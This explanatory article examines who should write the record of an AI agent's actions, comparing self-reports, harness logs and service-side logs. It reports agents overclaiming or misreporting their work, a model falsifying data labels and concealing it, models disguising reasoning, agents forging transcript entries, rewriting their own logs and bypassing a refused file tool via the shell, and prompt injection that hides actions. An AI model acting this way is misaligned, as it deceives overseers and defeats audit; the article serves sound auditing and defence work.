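# Who should write the record of what an AI agent did

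## What the record is, who can write it and how it can be wrong

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by acting through tools, such as a shell, an email account or a payment service. Customers, auditors and courts rely on the record of its actions, also called a log, transcript or audit trail, to establish afterwards what it did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for authorised parties to be able to both reconstruct and verify what an agent did. Reconstruction requires a detailed log, while verification also requires some reason to believe the log, which depends a good deal on whose software wrote it.

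Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a small example. A firm deploys a document agent that may read one matter folder, summarise it and email documents. The firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve every external email with an attachment before it goes out. In March 2026 the firm's mail gateway, the server that all external email passes through, logs four such emails from the agent's account. The agent's own log shows three, though its signatures are valid and it has no visible signs of tampering. Zhao constructed these records for teaching and ran no agent, so the example isn't evidence of how often real logs fall short. It does show that valid signatures and an intact appearance don't prove a log is complete.

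### One email, step by step

Several parties handle each email, and any of them could keep an entry about it. The operator is the firm that deploys the agent. The harness is the software that runs the agent. It passes messages to the model, executes the model's tool calls and usually writes the log. The model provider runs the model and responds to the harness's requests. A service provider runs whatever the agent acts on. Here that is the mail gateway, which belongs to another department of the same firm.

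Suppose a user asks the agent to send a document to outside counsel. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that follows. The harness builds a prompt from its standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the session history and the user's request, and passes it to the model. The model returns structured text that names a tool, `send_email`, and its arguments, a recipient and an attachment. The harness, not the model, sends the email by parsing that text and running the tool. It then appends the result to the list of messages and calls the model again. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches its step limit.

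In Zhao's case, the records of one email, labelled tx-19, agree with one another. The firm's authorization server, which issues permissions called grants, logged a user's approval for that recipient and that exact file at 10:02:11. The agent's entry is timestamped 10:02:14. The gateway logged delivery at 10:02:15, along with a hash of the attachment (a fingerprint that changes if the file does) that it had computed itself. The recipient's mail server, which is outside the firm, could hold another entry.

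| Step | Party | What it can record at first hand | What it cannot establish alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | User | The words of the request | What the agent then did |
| Model call | Model provider | The messages received and the reply, including the call to `send_email` | Whether the harness ran the tool |
| Approval | Authorization server (identity team) | Which account approved which recipient and file | Whether the email went out |
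| Tool call | Harness (operator) | The arguments passed and the result returned | Whether the email arrived |
| Delivery | Mail gateway (IT department) | Account, recipient and attachment hash | Who or what was using the account |
| Receipt | Recipient's mail server | The message as it arrived | What prompted it |

Zhao says the agent writes its own log. Strictly, the model only returns text, and a program has to write the entry to a file. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks, and in all of them the harness is the only program that writes the log. The difference matters when something goes wrong, because a model can misdescribe its own actions while the harness logs the real tool call, and a harness can drop a reply that the model gave.

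The gateway's entry has a different standing because the gateway sits at the point where the action takes effect. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) want services to log each request "as observed at the boundary, not as reported by the Agent". Their paper, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, is an individual draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, and it is unclear about who writes the agent's records. One passage has the agent generate the records of its actions, but another defines those same records as captures made at the boundary where the action took effect, so the writer could be something other than the agent.

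### Three faults and four questions

A record can be false by omission (an event has no entry), by alteration (an entry misstates the event) or by fabrication (an entry describes something that never happened). If the agent did send the fourth email, its log has an omission. An entry that gives counsel's address for a message that went to a newspaper is an alteration. An entry that records a document as sent on the day of a deadline is a fabrication if the gateway handled no such message. All three can happen without anyone intending to deceive; for example, a harness that crashes after sending an email but before writing the entry leaves an omission.

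Alterations are hard to recognise because they can look like the other two faults at once. An auditor who compares the two logs finds a delivery to the newspaper with no entry, and an entry for counsel with no delivery. To see that both concern the same email, the auditor needs a correlation identifier, a label that stays with the email in every system that handles it.

Arguments about agent logs often conflate four separate questions. The most basic is whether an entry was true when its writer made it. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST, requires an audit record to establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome and the identities involved. A fabricated entry can meet all of these requirements, so a reader who doubts an entry needs an account from another party that handled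 the event.

An entry has integrity if it has not changed since it was written. Hash chains and signatures can show this, within limits, but the signatures on the firm's log show nothing else about its entries.

A log is complete if every event of the relevant kind has an entry. The three entries in the firm's log could all be true and unaltered, but the log would still be incomplete if the agent sent four emails in March and logged only three. Reading the entries more closely would not reveal the omission, because the log would be identical if the agent had sent only three. As Zhao points out, an international standard for auditing company accounts distinguishes occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event was recorded). A log can also be complete for one kind of event but not another. The gateway's log may cover every external email and contain nothing about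 a file that the agent uploaded to a website.

It is still unclear who or what sent the fourth email. Zhao gives three explanations: the agent sent it by a path that its log does not cover, the log lost the entry, or a person used the same account. The gateway recorded the account but not who or what was using it. Zhao therefore calls the email "undecidable" until some further record turns up, such as an identifier for the program that connected to the gateway. For an email labelled tx-23, the question is whether the user authorised it. The agent's log holds a confirmation from its chat interface under a named user, but the authorization server, whose log is complete for the period, has no matching grant. The confirmation shows that the interface logged an event under that user's account, but not that the user authorised the email in the way the policy requires. Neither a confirmation nor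 a grant could show what the user understood.

Agents make it harder to establish who was behind an action than it was with ordinary software. Non-repudiation is the security term for evidence strong enough that a person cannot later deny an action. NIST gives sending an email as an example, and extends the idea to a process acting on someone's behalf. But according to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, an agent has no identity of its own in the system. User requests, tool output, files and installed skills all lead to actions that carry the user's full authority. A service's log may therefore name the same user whether that person asked for the action or the agent was following an instruction buried in a document.

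Policy drafts sometimes merge these questions. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), invites comment on how to get agents to keep a "tamper-proof and verifiable" log of what they do and what they intend to do. It asks separately how to bind actions back to human authorization, but its wording assumes that the agent writes the log. A log of false entries could still be tamper-proof, and so meet one of the two requirements.

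### The reference monitor

The worry that a program might get at the controls meant to restrain it is much older than AI agents. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, dealt with computers shared by people with different security clearances. The dangerous user was one who already had legitimate access and could write programs, because such a user might modify the operating system to bypass its checks or suspend them. Anderson's answer was the reference monitor. Every attempt by any program to reach another program, a piece of data or a device goes through a check against a list of what that user may do. One can picture the list as a table with users and programs down the side, resources along the top and permissions in the cells. Whatever hardware and software performs the check must meet three requirements:

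- It must be tamper-proof. If a user can change the mechanism, its checks are worthless.
- It must always be invoked. If the check is suspended for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody has grounds for believing that it works correctly and is always invoked. This is the same, Anderson (1972) adds in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, as requiring that it be capable of proof.

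Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran in a state that suspended this check, so the mechanism was not always invoked. Treating the whole operating system as the mechanism would not meet the requirements, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. The system also failed the self-protection requirement, as several successful penetration exercises had already shown.

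A reference monitor permits or refuses actions and does not log them, but a component that every action must pass through is also a place where someone could record every action. Because actions cannot bypass it, it guards against omission, and its resistance to tampering guards against alteration and fabrication by the parties being watched. Its small size gives an outsider some basis for believing that these protections work. The firm's mail gateway comes fairly close to being such a component for email. However well built, it would not settle who sent the fourth message. Anderson states that the concept presupposes positive identification of all users at all times, and a shared account does not provide that.

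Agents fit the scheme badly. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an operating system's untrusted user and the harness to its kernel, the privileged core that controls access. But in many of the open-source assistants they studied, the model's output, the tools, the memory and the file access all share one trust domain, and no more privileged component enforces the rules. An operating system can also protect a log by making it append-only or restricting who may write to its directory, whereas most of these agents keep a plain log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. According to *Ring-0 by Default*, the kernel writes an operating system's audit trail, but the process being audited writes an agent's transcript, to files that its own tools can modify.

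### Separate jobs, and a test for collusion

Conventional security controls are meant to keep audit data out of reach of whoever is being audited. One NIST control stores audit records on a physically separate system, so that an intruder who takes over the audited machine does not also get its records. Another limits who may manage logging, because privileged users who are being audited could interfere with it or change the records. A third requires two people to approve deleting or moving audit data, and NIST suggests rotating that duty to make collusion less likely.

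Most of this concerns entries that already exist. An intruder on the audited machine can still submit false entries, which a well-guarded store will preserve. Writing, storing and signing a record are separate jobs that different parties may hold. Kühlewind and Birkholz build their architecture on this separation and add roles for attesting to the environment that produced a record and for auditing the result. They also allow one party to hold several roles, but warn of a risk of collusion when an agent's host is also its recorder. If the harness writes the entries and an outside company signs and stores them, the company can vouch for what it received and when, but not for the email the entries describe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divides the work differently, with developers building the logging, deployers configuring its protection against tampering,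 and whoever operates the orchestration layer keeping the trail coherent across several agents. All of these parties may be on the side under audit.

A useful test of any design is to ask what each party could omit, alter or invent alone, and what it could do only by colluding with another. In the firm's case, the team that runs the agent can do all three to the agent's log, since it controls the harness that writes the entries. The team would need the IT department's help to remove the fourth email from the gateway's log, assuming that the agent's own credentials do not give access to it. But all three logs come from departments of one firm, and a manager with authority over those departments could have the logs changed to agree. The manager still could not change the records on the recipient's server or an outside model provider's copy of the calls.

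The test must also cover the second writer. Zhao's formal model assumes that the audited party may leave actions out but never invents one, and that independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them. These assumptions make the proofs tractable but are too strong for judging a design. Someone in the IT department could add a delivery that never took place, which would be a fourth explanation for the fourth email. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their architecture does not solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened at its boundary, or of operators who collude across every role.

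Parties can also fail together without colluding. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades an audit's independence by who performs it, what technical base it runs on and what evidence it uses. If two agents on the same base confirm each other, the paper counts them as one opinion. Similarly, if the harness and the log collector share a server, one intruder with full control of it can falsify both accounts.

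## A record written by the agent itself

The simplest design lets the agent write its own account of what it did. The model composes the text, and a program saves it. This account is usually a closing summary for the user. An agent may also keep a file as it works, so that a later session can pick up the task. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that kept its tally of outstanding tasks in a file called `STATE.md`. There were six old tasks and four new ones, but the agent reported fourteen, and it corrected the file only after the user asked where the number had come from.

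In some designs, the agent signs each entry with a cryptographic key that it holds. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. The harness or the model provider can keep that text.

### What only the agent can supply

Suppose the firm's agent emails a file to a newspaper. The gateway and the harness can log the email and every document the agent read beforehand, but not why the agent chose that address. The agent's reasoning might include the purpose of the email and the line in a retrieved document that changed its choice. The Singapore Consensus calls for developers to log reasoning traces to record how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced it.

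In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) want investigators to have the agent's chain of thought after an incident. It could help explain how a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material the agent reads, took effect. The paper also cites an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning contained its plan to cheat by skipping unit tests, whereas a list of commands would show only that the agent never ran them. Public incident databases seldom include chains of thought, because reporting is voluntary and the material can be sensitive.

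### Error, invention and deceit

An agent's account can be wrong for different reasons. One agent in Yang and colleagues' collection ran a code checker, kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked", and reported "All clean". Those lines showed only that the check had run, and a later run found a formatting error. This looks like an honest mistake. Another agent reported a step it hadn't taken. It said it had added a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them it had imported the tooltip code and never put the tooltip on the button.

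Deliberate misreporting is harder to establish, but tests have produced some evidence of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the developer's own account of its testing, describes a simulated research task on AI welfare that the evaluator Apollo Research gave the model. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. When questioned afterwards, the model sometimes stuck to its false account or did not mention the labels it had falsified.

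A reader who has only the agent's account sees the same confident sentence in all of these cases. Researchers therefore tend to leave intent out of their definitions. *MCAIR* (2026) counts a report as unfaithful if the agent did not complete the task but its final report presents the task as complete. An agent that admits failure counts as faithful. This definition is easy to apply, but it misses false statements in reports of successful tasks, such as the wrong tally in `STATE.md`.

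### How often agents misstate their work

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files. The five tasks included a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. Every set was small enough for the models to take in whole, and the prompt asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. The researchers then used the tool output to determine which files the agent had read, counting a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared there. A separate model compared the result with the agent's report.

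Across twelve models and 1,140 runs, agents left at least one file entirely unread 67.9% of the time. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews the agent claimed to have read everything, in 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted the gap. The false claims are fabrications, since they describe reading that never happened. The silent gaps are harder to classify, because even a complete log of events would have no entry for an unread file. A reader would have to compare the log with the assignment to find the gap.

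Claude Opus 5, the best performer, gave misleading reports for 59.0% of its incomplete reviews, and GPT-5.6-luna did so for 96.2%. More capable models in the same family did no better. The false claims also hid missed defects. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. When required to delegate to subagents, agents generally covered more files but still failed to disclose 83–100% of the remaining gaps, depending on the model. The researchers deliberately made the tasks demanding and refined them by testing on Claude Opus, so these rates do not carry over to agent work in general.

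The figure is lower for ordinary work. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and compared each with the tool records that preceded it. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%. They counted a claim as unfaithful only if it conflicted with the records or went identifiably beyond them; the absence of a test was not enough.

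The breakdown of the faults comes from other material, 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. Overstated success accounted for 69.3%. Only 13 claims (3.8%) misstated whether or when the agent had taken an action, or what the action had changed. That is fairly encouraging for anyone who mainly wants a list of actions. But users had caught all of these claims, and a user is probably more likely to notice a broken feature than a command that never ran. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users reported, classifies 679 cases (10.3%) as agents misrepresenting their own actions. One user discovered only later that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, though it had reported doing so.

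In one case described by Yang and colleagues, a developer wanted changes added to an existing pull request, a proposal to merge code into a project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch to the code host and reported "Done". It had done all of this work, but the pull request tracked a branch in a contributor's separate copy of the project, and the agent had pushed to the main one. The developer noticed because the code host still showed conflicts on the pull request. The agent failed once more before it found the right destination and delivered the change. Its report had been false about whether the pull request was updated, which was what the developer needed to know, and the contrary evidence came from the code host, where the change was supposed to take effect.

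Developers now measure this behaviour too. On coding tasks that OpenAI chose because they tend to elicit dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't available, Sol failed to acknowledge the problem ten times as often as Astra did. These ratios suggest progress, but we can't tell from them how many of Astra's reports are false.

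In Anthropic's test, a model summarises a finished coding transcript containing failures that a user would probably miss. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's review of the company's system card, gives a dishonest-summary rate of 4.6% for Claude Fable 5, against 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Yet in Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, Fable 5 left files unread in 53 of 100 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of those. The two results are compatible because summarising someone else's transcript is a short task with the failures in the text, whereas in a long review the agent has to notice what it didn't do. A low rate on the summary test is therefore weak evidence about the reports agents write after their own long tasks.

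Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is partly to blame. If whoever grades a model's work can't tell a finished task from a convincing claim to have finished it, training rewards the claim, which is easier to produce. They did not test this explanation. OpenAI had earlier tried to correct the problem in its o3 model by rewarding admissions of failure on impossible tasks, but the later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. If the explanation is right, an agent's admission that it skipped something is more credible than its claim to have finished.

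### Reasoning as a record

A chain of thought is useful to an investigator only if it reflects what led to the answer. OpenAI tests this by making a controlled change to a task, such as adding a hint, and measuring whether the model's answers shift. A second model, the monitor, then reads the reasoning and judges whether the change influenced the answer. In other tests, the monitor judges which steps the model took, or whether it cheated. The score is the share of true cases that the monitor identifies as true, multiplied by the share of false cases that it identifies as false. A monitor that got 80% of the true cases and 90% of the false cases right would score 0.72.

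Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because it wrote less, sometimes nothing, and often left out the evidence the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when Astra reasoned at greater length, though not everywhere. On a set of health queries involving a patient's opinion, the added material shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale. But Astra's final answers to those queries acknowledged the material more often than Sol's did, so an investigator would want both the reasoning and the final answers.

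OpenAI also measured how far a model can shape its reasoning on request. The test pairs an exam question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain keywords or using only lowercase letters. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (the word fragments that models process), Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. A record consisting of that text would show nothing about how Astra reached its answer.

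These figures measure models' ability to disguise their reasoning when instructed, not how often they do so unprompted. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so a task too hard to solve without writing the steps down should still leave a readable trace. But the range of tasks Astra can do without written reasoning has grown greatly. Developers can also make the problem worse, as in research cited by Ezell and colleagues where penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behaviour.

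### What an agent's signature proves

To sign an entry, software computes a short code from the entry's exact text and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code fits the text, and changing a single character makes the check fail. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with access to the private key signed those words, but not that the words are true. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" when the service was healthy but still running an older version. If the agent had signed that report, the signature would have been valid.

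Signatures show where a message came from. According to the Singapore Consensus, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its outgoing web requests so that a receiving site can distinguish them from an impersonator's. This works because the site needs to verify the origin of the request, not an account of past events. A signed log entry contains such an account, and a reader may mistake proof of who wrote it for proof that it is accurate.

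Saying that the agent holds the key is also a little misleading. A model produces text, so a program has to sign for it, using a key stored in a file or held by a signing service. Whoever controls that program can sign entries the model never wrote. As with the firm's log, entries could also be missing even if every remaining entry has a valid signature.

### Where self-reports are worth having

The best argument for self-reports is that they take almost no effort to produce, can include explanations that other records can't provide, and reduce a long transcript to a short list of claims that someone can check. Yang and colleagues found no unfaithful claims in 62.76% of the reports they sampled. This is often good enough for debugging, because the developer can run the program, has every reason to notice if it fails, and can ask the agent what it was trying to do. Even a wrong explanation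 may suggest where to look for the problem.

Checking is also becoming easier. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that extracts the claims in a report and compares each with the preceding tool records. It caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.93% of its alarms were correct. The same model caught only 59.71% when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. The detector needs reliable tool records, and it can't catch actions the agent never mentions because it checks only the claims in the report.

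False claims that slip through offset some of the saving. When a user challenged one, resolving it took a median of three further user messages and 5.57 minutes of recorded agent time (mean 12.71 minutes), not counting the time users spent reading and thinking. An auditor who arrives months later is worse off than the developer, because there may be no running program to test and no user who remembers the task.

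### Who can falsify the agent's account

The model can omit, alter or invent anything in its summary or log file on its own. If its tools can also write to the harness's transcript, it may be able to falsify that too. Smyth and colleagues note that some OpenAI agents forged tool calls in their transcripts in July 2026. An outsider can also tamper with the agent's record by planting an instruction in a document that tells the agent to email a file and leave the email out of its summary.

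The operator can edit the agent's text as it passes through the harness and, if the signing key is on the operator's machine, sign the edited version. The model provider can change a reply before the harness receives it or withhold the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research, for example, had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought and had to use an older model for one of its comparisons. The operator and the provider can each act without the other's cooperation.

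If the firm in Zhao's example asked its agent about the fourth email, the answer might still provide a lead, such as the name of a document that contained the recipient's address, but a denial would be very weak evidence.

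## A record written by the harness that runs the agent

Researchers who caught agents misreporting their work mostly did so by comparing the agents' reports with tool records written by the harness. Dai and colleagues found in their audit that the harness normally writes these records. Nobody trains a harness to sound successful, and every tool call goes through it, so its log is much better evidence than the agent's own summary. But the harness can log only what reaches it. It also often keeps the log on the machine where the agent's tools run, and the operator controls both.

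### From tool call to log entry

Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, sets out thirty decisions that the developer of a harness has to make, several of which determine what ends up in the log. The paper draws on Joshi's own desktop harness, Crewroom, and on manual tests of ten others. For an email to outside counsel, a harness that logs both before and after acting would go through these steps:

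1. The harness parses the model's reply and finds a call to `send_email`, with a call identifier that distinguishes it from any other calls.
2. The harness checks the call against its policy. It can allow the call, refuse it or hold it until a person approves.
3. The harness writes an entry with the tool, the arguments, the time and the policy decision, and marks it as pending.
4. The harness runs the tool, which hands the email to the mail gateway.
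5. The harness writes the outcome under the same call identifier, then passes the result to the model.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) argues for checking permission at each tool call instead of relying on a broad credential given to the agent at the start. That is also a good time to log the call, because the request is complete and the tool has not yet run.

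Mistakes can enter at several of these steps. A harness may discard a reply that it can't handle, as with the dropped tool calls that Dai and colleagues found. The entry may also describe a different command from the one that ran. This can happen, for example, when a harness types commands into a terminal. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) reports trouble with history expansion, a shell feature that treats an exclamation mark as a reference to an earlier command. One Qwen2.5 model ran into it in 14 test episodes, 4 of which ended in a false confirmation. Another ran into it in 12, with 1 false confirmation. When the researchers switched off expansion and completion before typing, none of the typed commands changed. A log that copied its arguments from the model's reply would show the intended command whether or not the shell had changed it.

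A harness can record an outcome against the wrong call. Agents often run several tools at once, and some harnesses match results to calls in the order the calls started. If the second call finishes first, the harness marks the first as finished. The log could then swap the outcomes of two emails sent in parallel and show a bounced message as delivered. Joshi recommends matching by call identifier, although weaker models sometimes produce blank or duplicate identifiers. Another bug on Joshi's list stores a turn that ended in an error as "completed".

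### What a crash leaves behind

A simpler harness might skip the pending entry and write once, after the tool has run. The difference shows when the harness crashes.

| Moment of the crash | Did the email go out? | Log with one entry, after the action | Log with entries before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the tool runs | No | Nothing | Pending |
| After the email leaves, before the harness writes the outcome | Yes | Nothing | Pending |
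| After the harness writes the outcome | Yes | Sent | Pending, then sent |

In the second case, the simpler log has an omission that nobody would suspect from reading it. The fuller log has an entry still marked "pending", so an auditor knows which email to look up at the gateway. But an auditor who took "pending" to mean "sent" would be wrong in the first case, where no email was sent.

Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe a harness built at Amazon in which one component, the sequencer, is the only writer of an agent's log. The sequencer stores each record before anything that the record authorises leaves the process. After a crash, the next process closes whatever the crashed process left open. They acknowledge that an action and the record of its result are separate operations, so a crash between them can leave a call that the service provider has to reconcile or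 safely repeat. Reordering the harness's writes can't remove this gap, because an action such as sending an email takes effect on another server.

Crewroom gives an interrupted call a substitute result, "outcome unknown, check before repeating". This also helps the agent, which might otherwise send an email twice. After a crash, Crewroom attaches the same label to calls that never started, though "not run" would be more informative.

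Crewroom writes each record by handing it to the operating system, so the record survives if the harness process dies. A power failure can still destroy records that the operating system has not yet put on the disk, including the pending entry for an email that has already gone out. A harness can force every record onto the disk before acting, but this is slower.

The record can show a false outcome even without a crash. When Joshi interrupted a 30-second command in Crewroom's one-shot mode, the result "aborted before completion" came back immediately, but the command kept running and finished its work in all three trials. *Ring-0 by Default* found a similar problem in Claude Code, whose stop tool reported success while the process kept running. An "aborted" entry is therefore good evidence that someone tried to stop an action, but weaker evidence that the action stopped.

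### No entry, no action

A harness fails closed if it blocks any action it can't log. For example, if the disk is full, an email the agent tries to send won't go out. A harness that fails open would send the email anyway, and the record would omit it.

Microsoft's *Audit*, a documentation page for an agent called entrabot, describes a wrapper that logs "pending" before each call to Microsoft's file service and "success" or "failure" afterwards. If the first write fails, the operation should not proceed, but the logging module only raises an error, and the code that called it has to stop the operation. If a developer forgets to include that step in a new tool, the tool can act without a record.

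Entrabot also gives the model a logging tool, with an instruction to use it before acting on the user's behalf. Entries the model logs with this tool are self-reports, even though they are in the same file as the wrapper's entries. An auditor would need to know which code path produced each entry.

If the harness fails closed, anything that stops the log also stops the agent. That seems acceptable for payments and external emails, where an unrecorded action could be harmful. For an agent that restarts failed servers, an operator might reasonably accept a gap in the log instead.

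### Actions that bypass the harness

Anderson's scheme requires every access to go through a reference monitor. A harness can meet this requirement if the agent has only a few narrow tools, such as one that sends a single email, but not if the agent has a shell, which can run almost any program. As *Kairos* (2026) puts it, monitors at this layer "see only the actions an agent declares". If the agent runs a script that sends five emails, for example, the harness logs the command that started the script and perhaps whatever the script printed, so its log is complete for tool calls but not for emails.

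*Ring-0 by Default* tested a closely related weakness in three command-line coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In some runs, the researchers replaced the model with a script that issued tool calls, to test what each harness would block regardless of the model's behavior. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the agent's workspace, but a shell command could write to the same location. In the mode that skips approval prompts, shell commands could write outside the workspace in all three products. With a real model, Gemini CLI's agent wrote outside the workspace through the shell in all five runs, four times after the file tool had refused.

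These tests concerned permission checks, but any logging that a developer attaches to individual tools has the same gap. Entrabot's wrapper would record nothing about a file that some other program changed.

One remedy is to remove the agent's access to the shell. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) describes a test framework in which agents can act only through a fixed set of tools connected to mock services. The framework logs every call and takes snapshots of the environment before and after each run. This approach suits tests better than daily work, where coding agents get much of their usefulness from the shell.

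Another option is to record at a lower level. To find out whether their attacks on four open-source assistants had worked, Pirch and colleagues attached probes to the operating system's kernel instead of relying on the assistants' logs. The probes followed every process the assistants started, including those inside containers. *Kairos* similarly places its monitor on the host, where it captures all input and output regardless of which tool the agent used. Such a monitor doesn't depend on the harness, but it records less about what the agent was trying to do.

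### Agents that can write to their own log

A reference monitor must also be tamper-proof, and most open-source assistants keep plain log files that are not. Pirch and colleagues tried to tamper with the logs of their four assistants. A tester sent each assistant a secret, which ended up in its session log, and later asked the assistant over a chat channel to delete the log's contents. They counted an attack as successful if it worked within three attempts.

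OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw all failed the test. IronClaw, a version designed for security, failed with each of the four models the researchers tried. NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a container that prevents it from changing its own configuration. The container protected the host machine, but the log was inside it with the agent. Only Nanobot passed, and the researchers had switched on its sandbox, which is off by default.

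The coding agents did little better. *Ring-0 by Default* found that Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts in the mode that skips approval prompts. Gemini CLI blocked this because it filters out a certain kind of shell command, not because it protects the file. When the researchers added a forged record in the right format to a saved transcript and resumed the session, all three products loaded it as a message from the user, each in eight runs out of eight. A forged record could therefore mislead an auditor about what the user had asked for and also give the agent new instructions.

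Records of an agent's settings have the same weakness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) proposes a standard description of a harness's setup, including its tools and permissions. It warns that if the system generates this description itself, an agent that can switch off an approval step could also omit that change from the description.

Proposals for controlling untrusted agents depend on a transcript that the agent cannot write. *Ring-0 by Default* argues more broadly that without an independent log, no other defence has a reliable record to check against. A harness can meet part of this requirement. L3M keeps each agent's log outside the directories where the agent works, so the agent can reach it only through tools the harness provides. Pirch and colleagues recommend giving only the harness write access and storing the log in append-only or sealed form. These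 measures protect the log from the agent, but not from whoever runs the harness.

### Code small enough to check

Of the four assistants, Nanobot comes closest to being small enough to verify. Its core loop has fewer than 6,000 lines, which one person could read in a few days. But small code isn't necessarily secure. Nanobot keeps its core short by moving most functions into tools, and Pirch and colleagues point out that this helps only if the tools have fewer privileges than the core. In their tests, a malicious skill (an add-on set of instructions and programs) could still overwrite Nanobot's memory files.

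L3M relies on proof instead. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about a program, and the proofs are about the code that actually runs. One theorem shows that a file tool can't name a path outside the agent's permitted directories. It covers only the text of the path, so the harness has to check at run time for links that lead elsewhere. This is far more assurance than most harnesses offer, but none of the seven guarantees the paper highlights is about whether the log is complete.

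Most developers have neither a tiny harness nor a proof, so they must rely on testing. Joshi turned the thirty decisions into a checklist and applied it to Crewroom, which passed eleven items, failed fourteen and wasn't tested on five. It passed the item on logging an action before it runs, but failed the one on stopping an action reliably. Joshi built Crewroom and was the only assessor, so another assessor might score it differently. Still, fourteen failures in a harness whose developer wrote the checklist suggest that errors of this kind are common.

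### Auditable Agents: three studies

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can hold an agent system to account unless it produces adequate evidence of its actions. The paper supports this with separate studies of the security of existing projects, the overhead of recording before execution, and what an auditor can recover when logs are missing.

The security study used an Agent Audit scan of six open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. Agent Audit examines source code without running it and flags patterns that match its security rules. It produced 617 findings, classed 269 (44%) as critical, and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without validating it.

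Nian and colleagues argue that a system with such basic weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. The inference is plausible but loose, because a harness can log a dangerous command accurately. The scan did not measure how many actions went unrecorded. Each of its 617 findings is a warning about code, not an observed attack, and together they are better evidence that someone could take over these agents than that the agents' logs are wrong.

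The cost study used Aegis, a program that sits between the model's tool call and its execution. Aegis extracts the text from a call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk and applies the operator's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It records the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision, and signs the records.

Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds to each call over 1,000 consecutive calls. The delay was below 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and below 23.1 for 99%. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so a user wouldn't notice. The listed components of the delay include a network round trip and the policy check, but not forcing each record onto the disk, so a log designed to survive power failures might add more delay. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a set the researchers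 assembled, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

The speed result removes one excuse for logging only after the fact. Aegis checks tool calls, so the result doesn't solve the problem of the shell. Its record of which agent made a call is also more reliable than its record of which user or other agent started the task.

The recovery study examined what an auditor could learn from an agent's final text alone. As each agent wrote, software slightly shifted its choice of words according to a secret key, which left a kind of watermark in the text. An auditor with the keys can use the watermark to estimate which agent wrote each part. In teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 81.8–86.7% of tokens correctly. In a harder test, with all agent identifiers removed, attribution fell to 21.5–24.5%, against 0–4.2% for the comparison methods.

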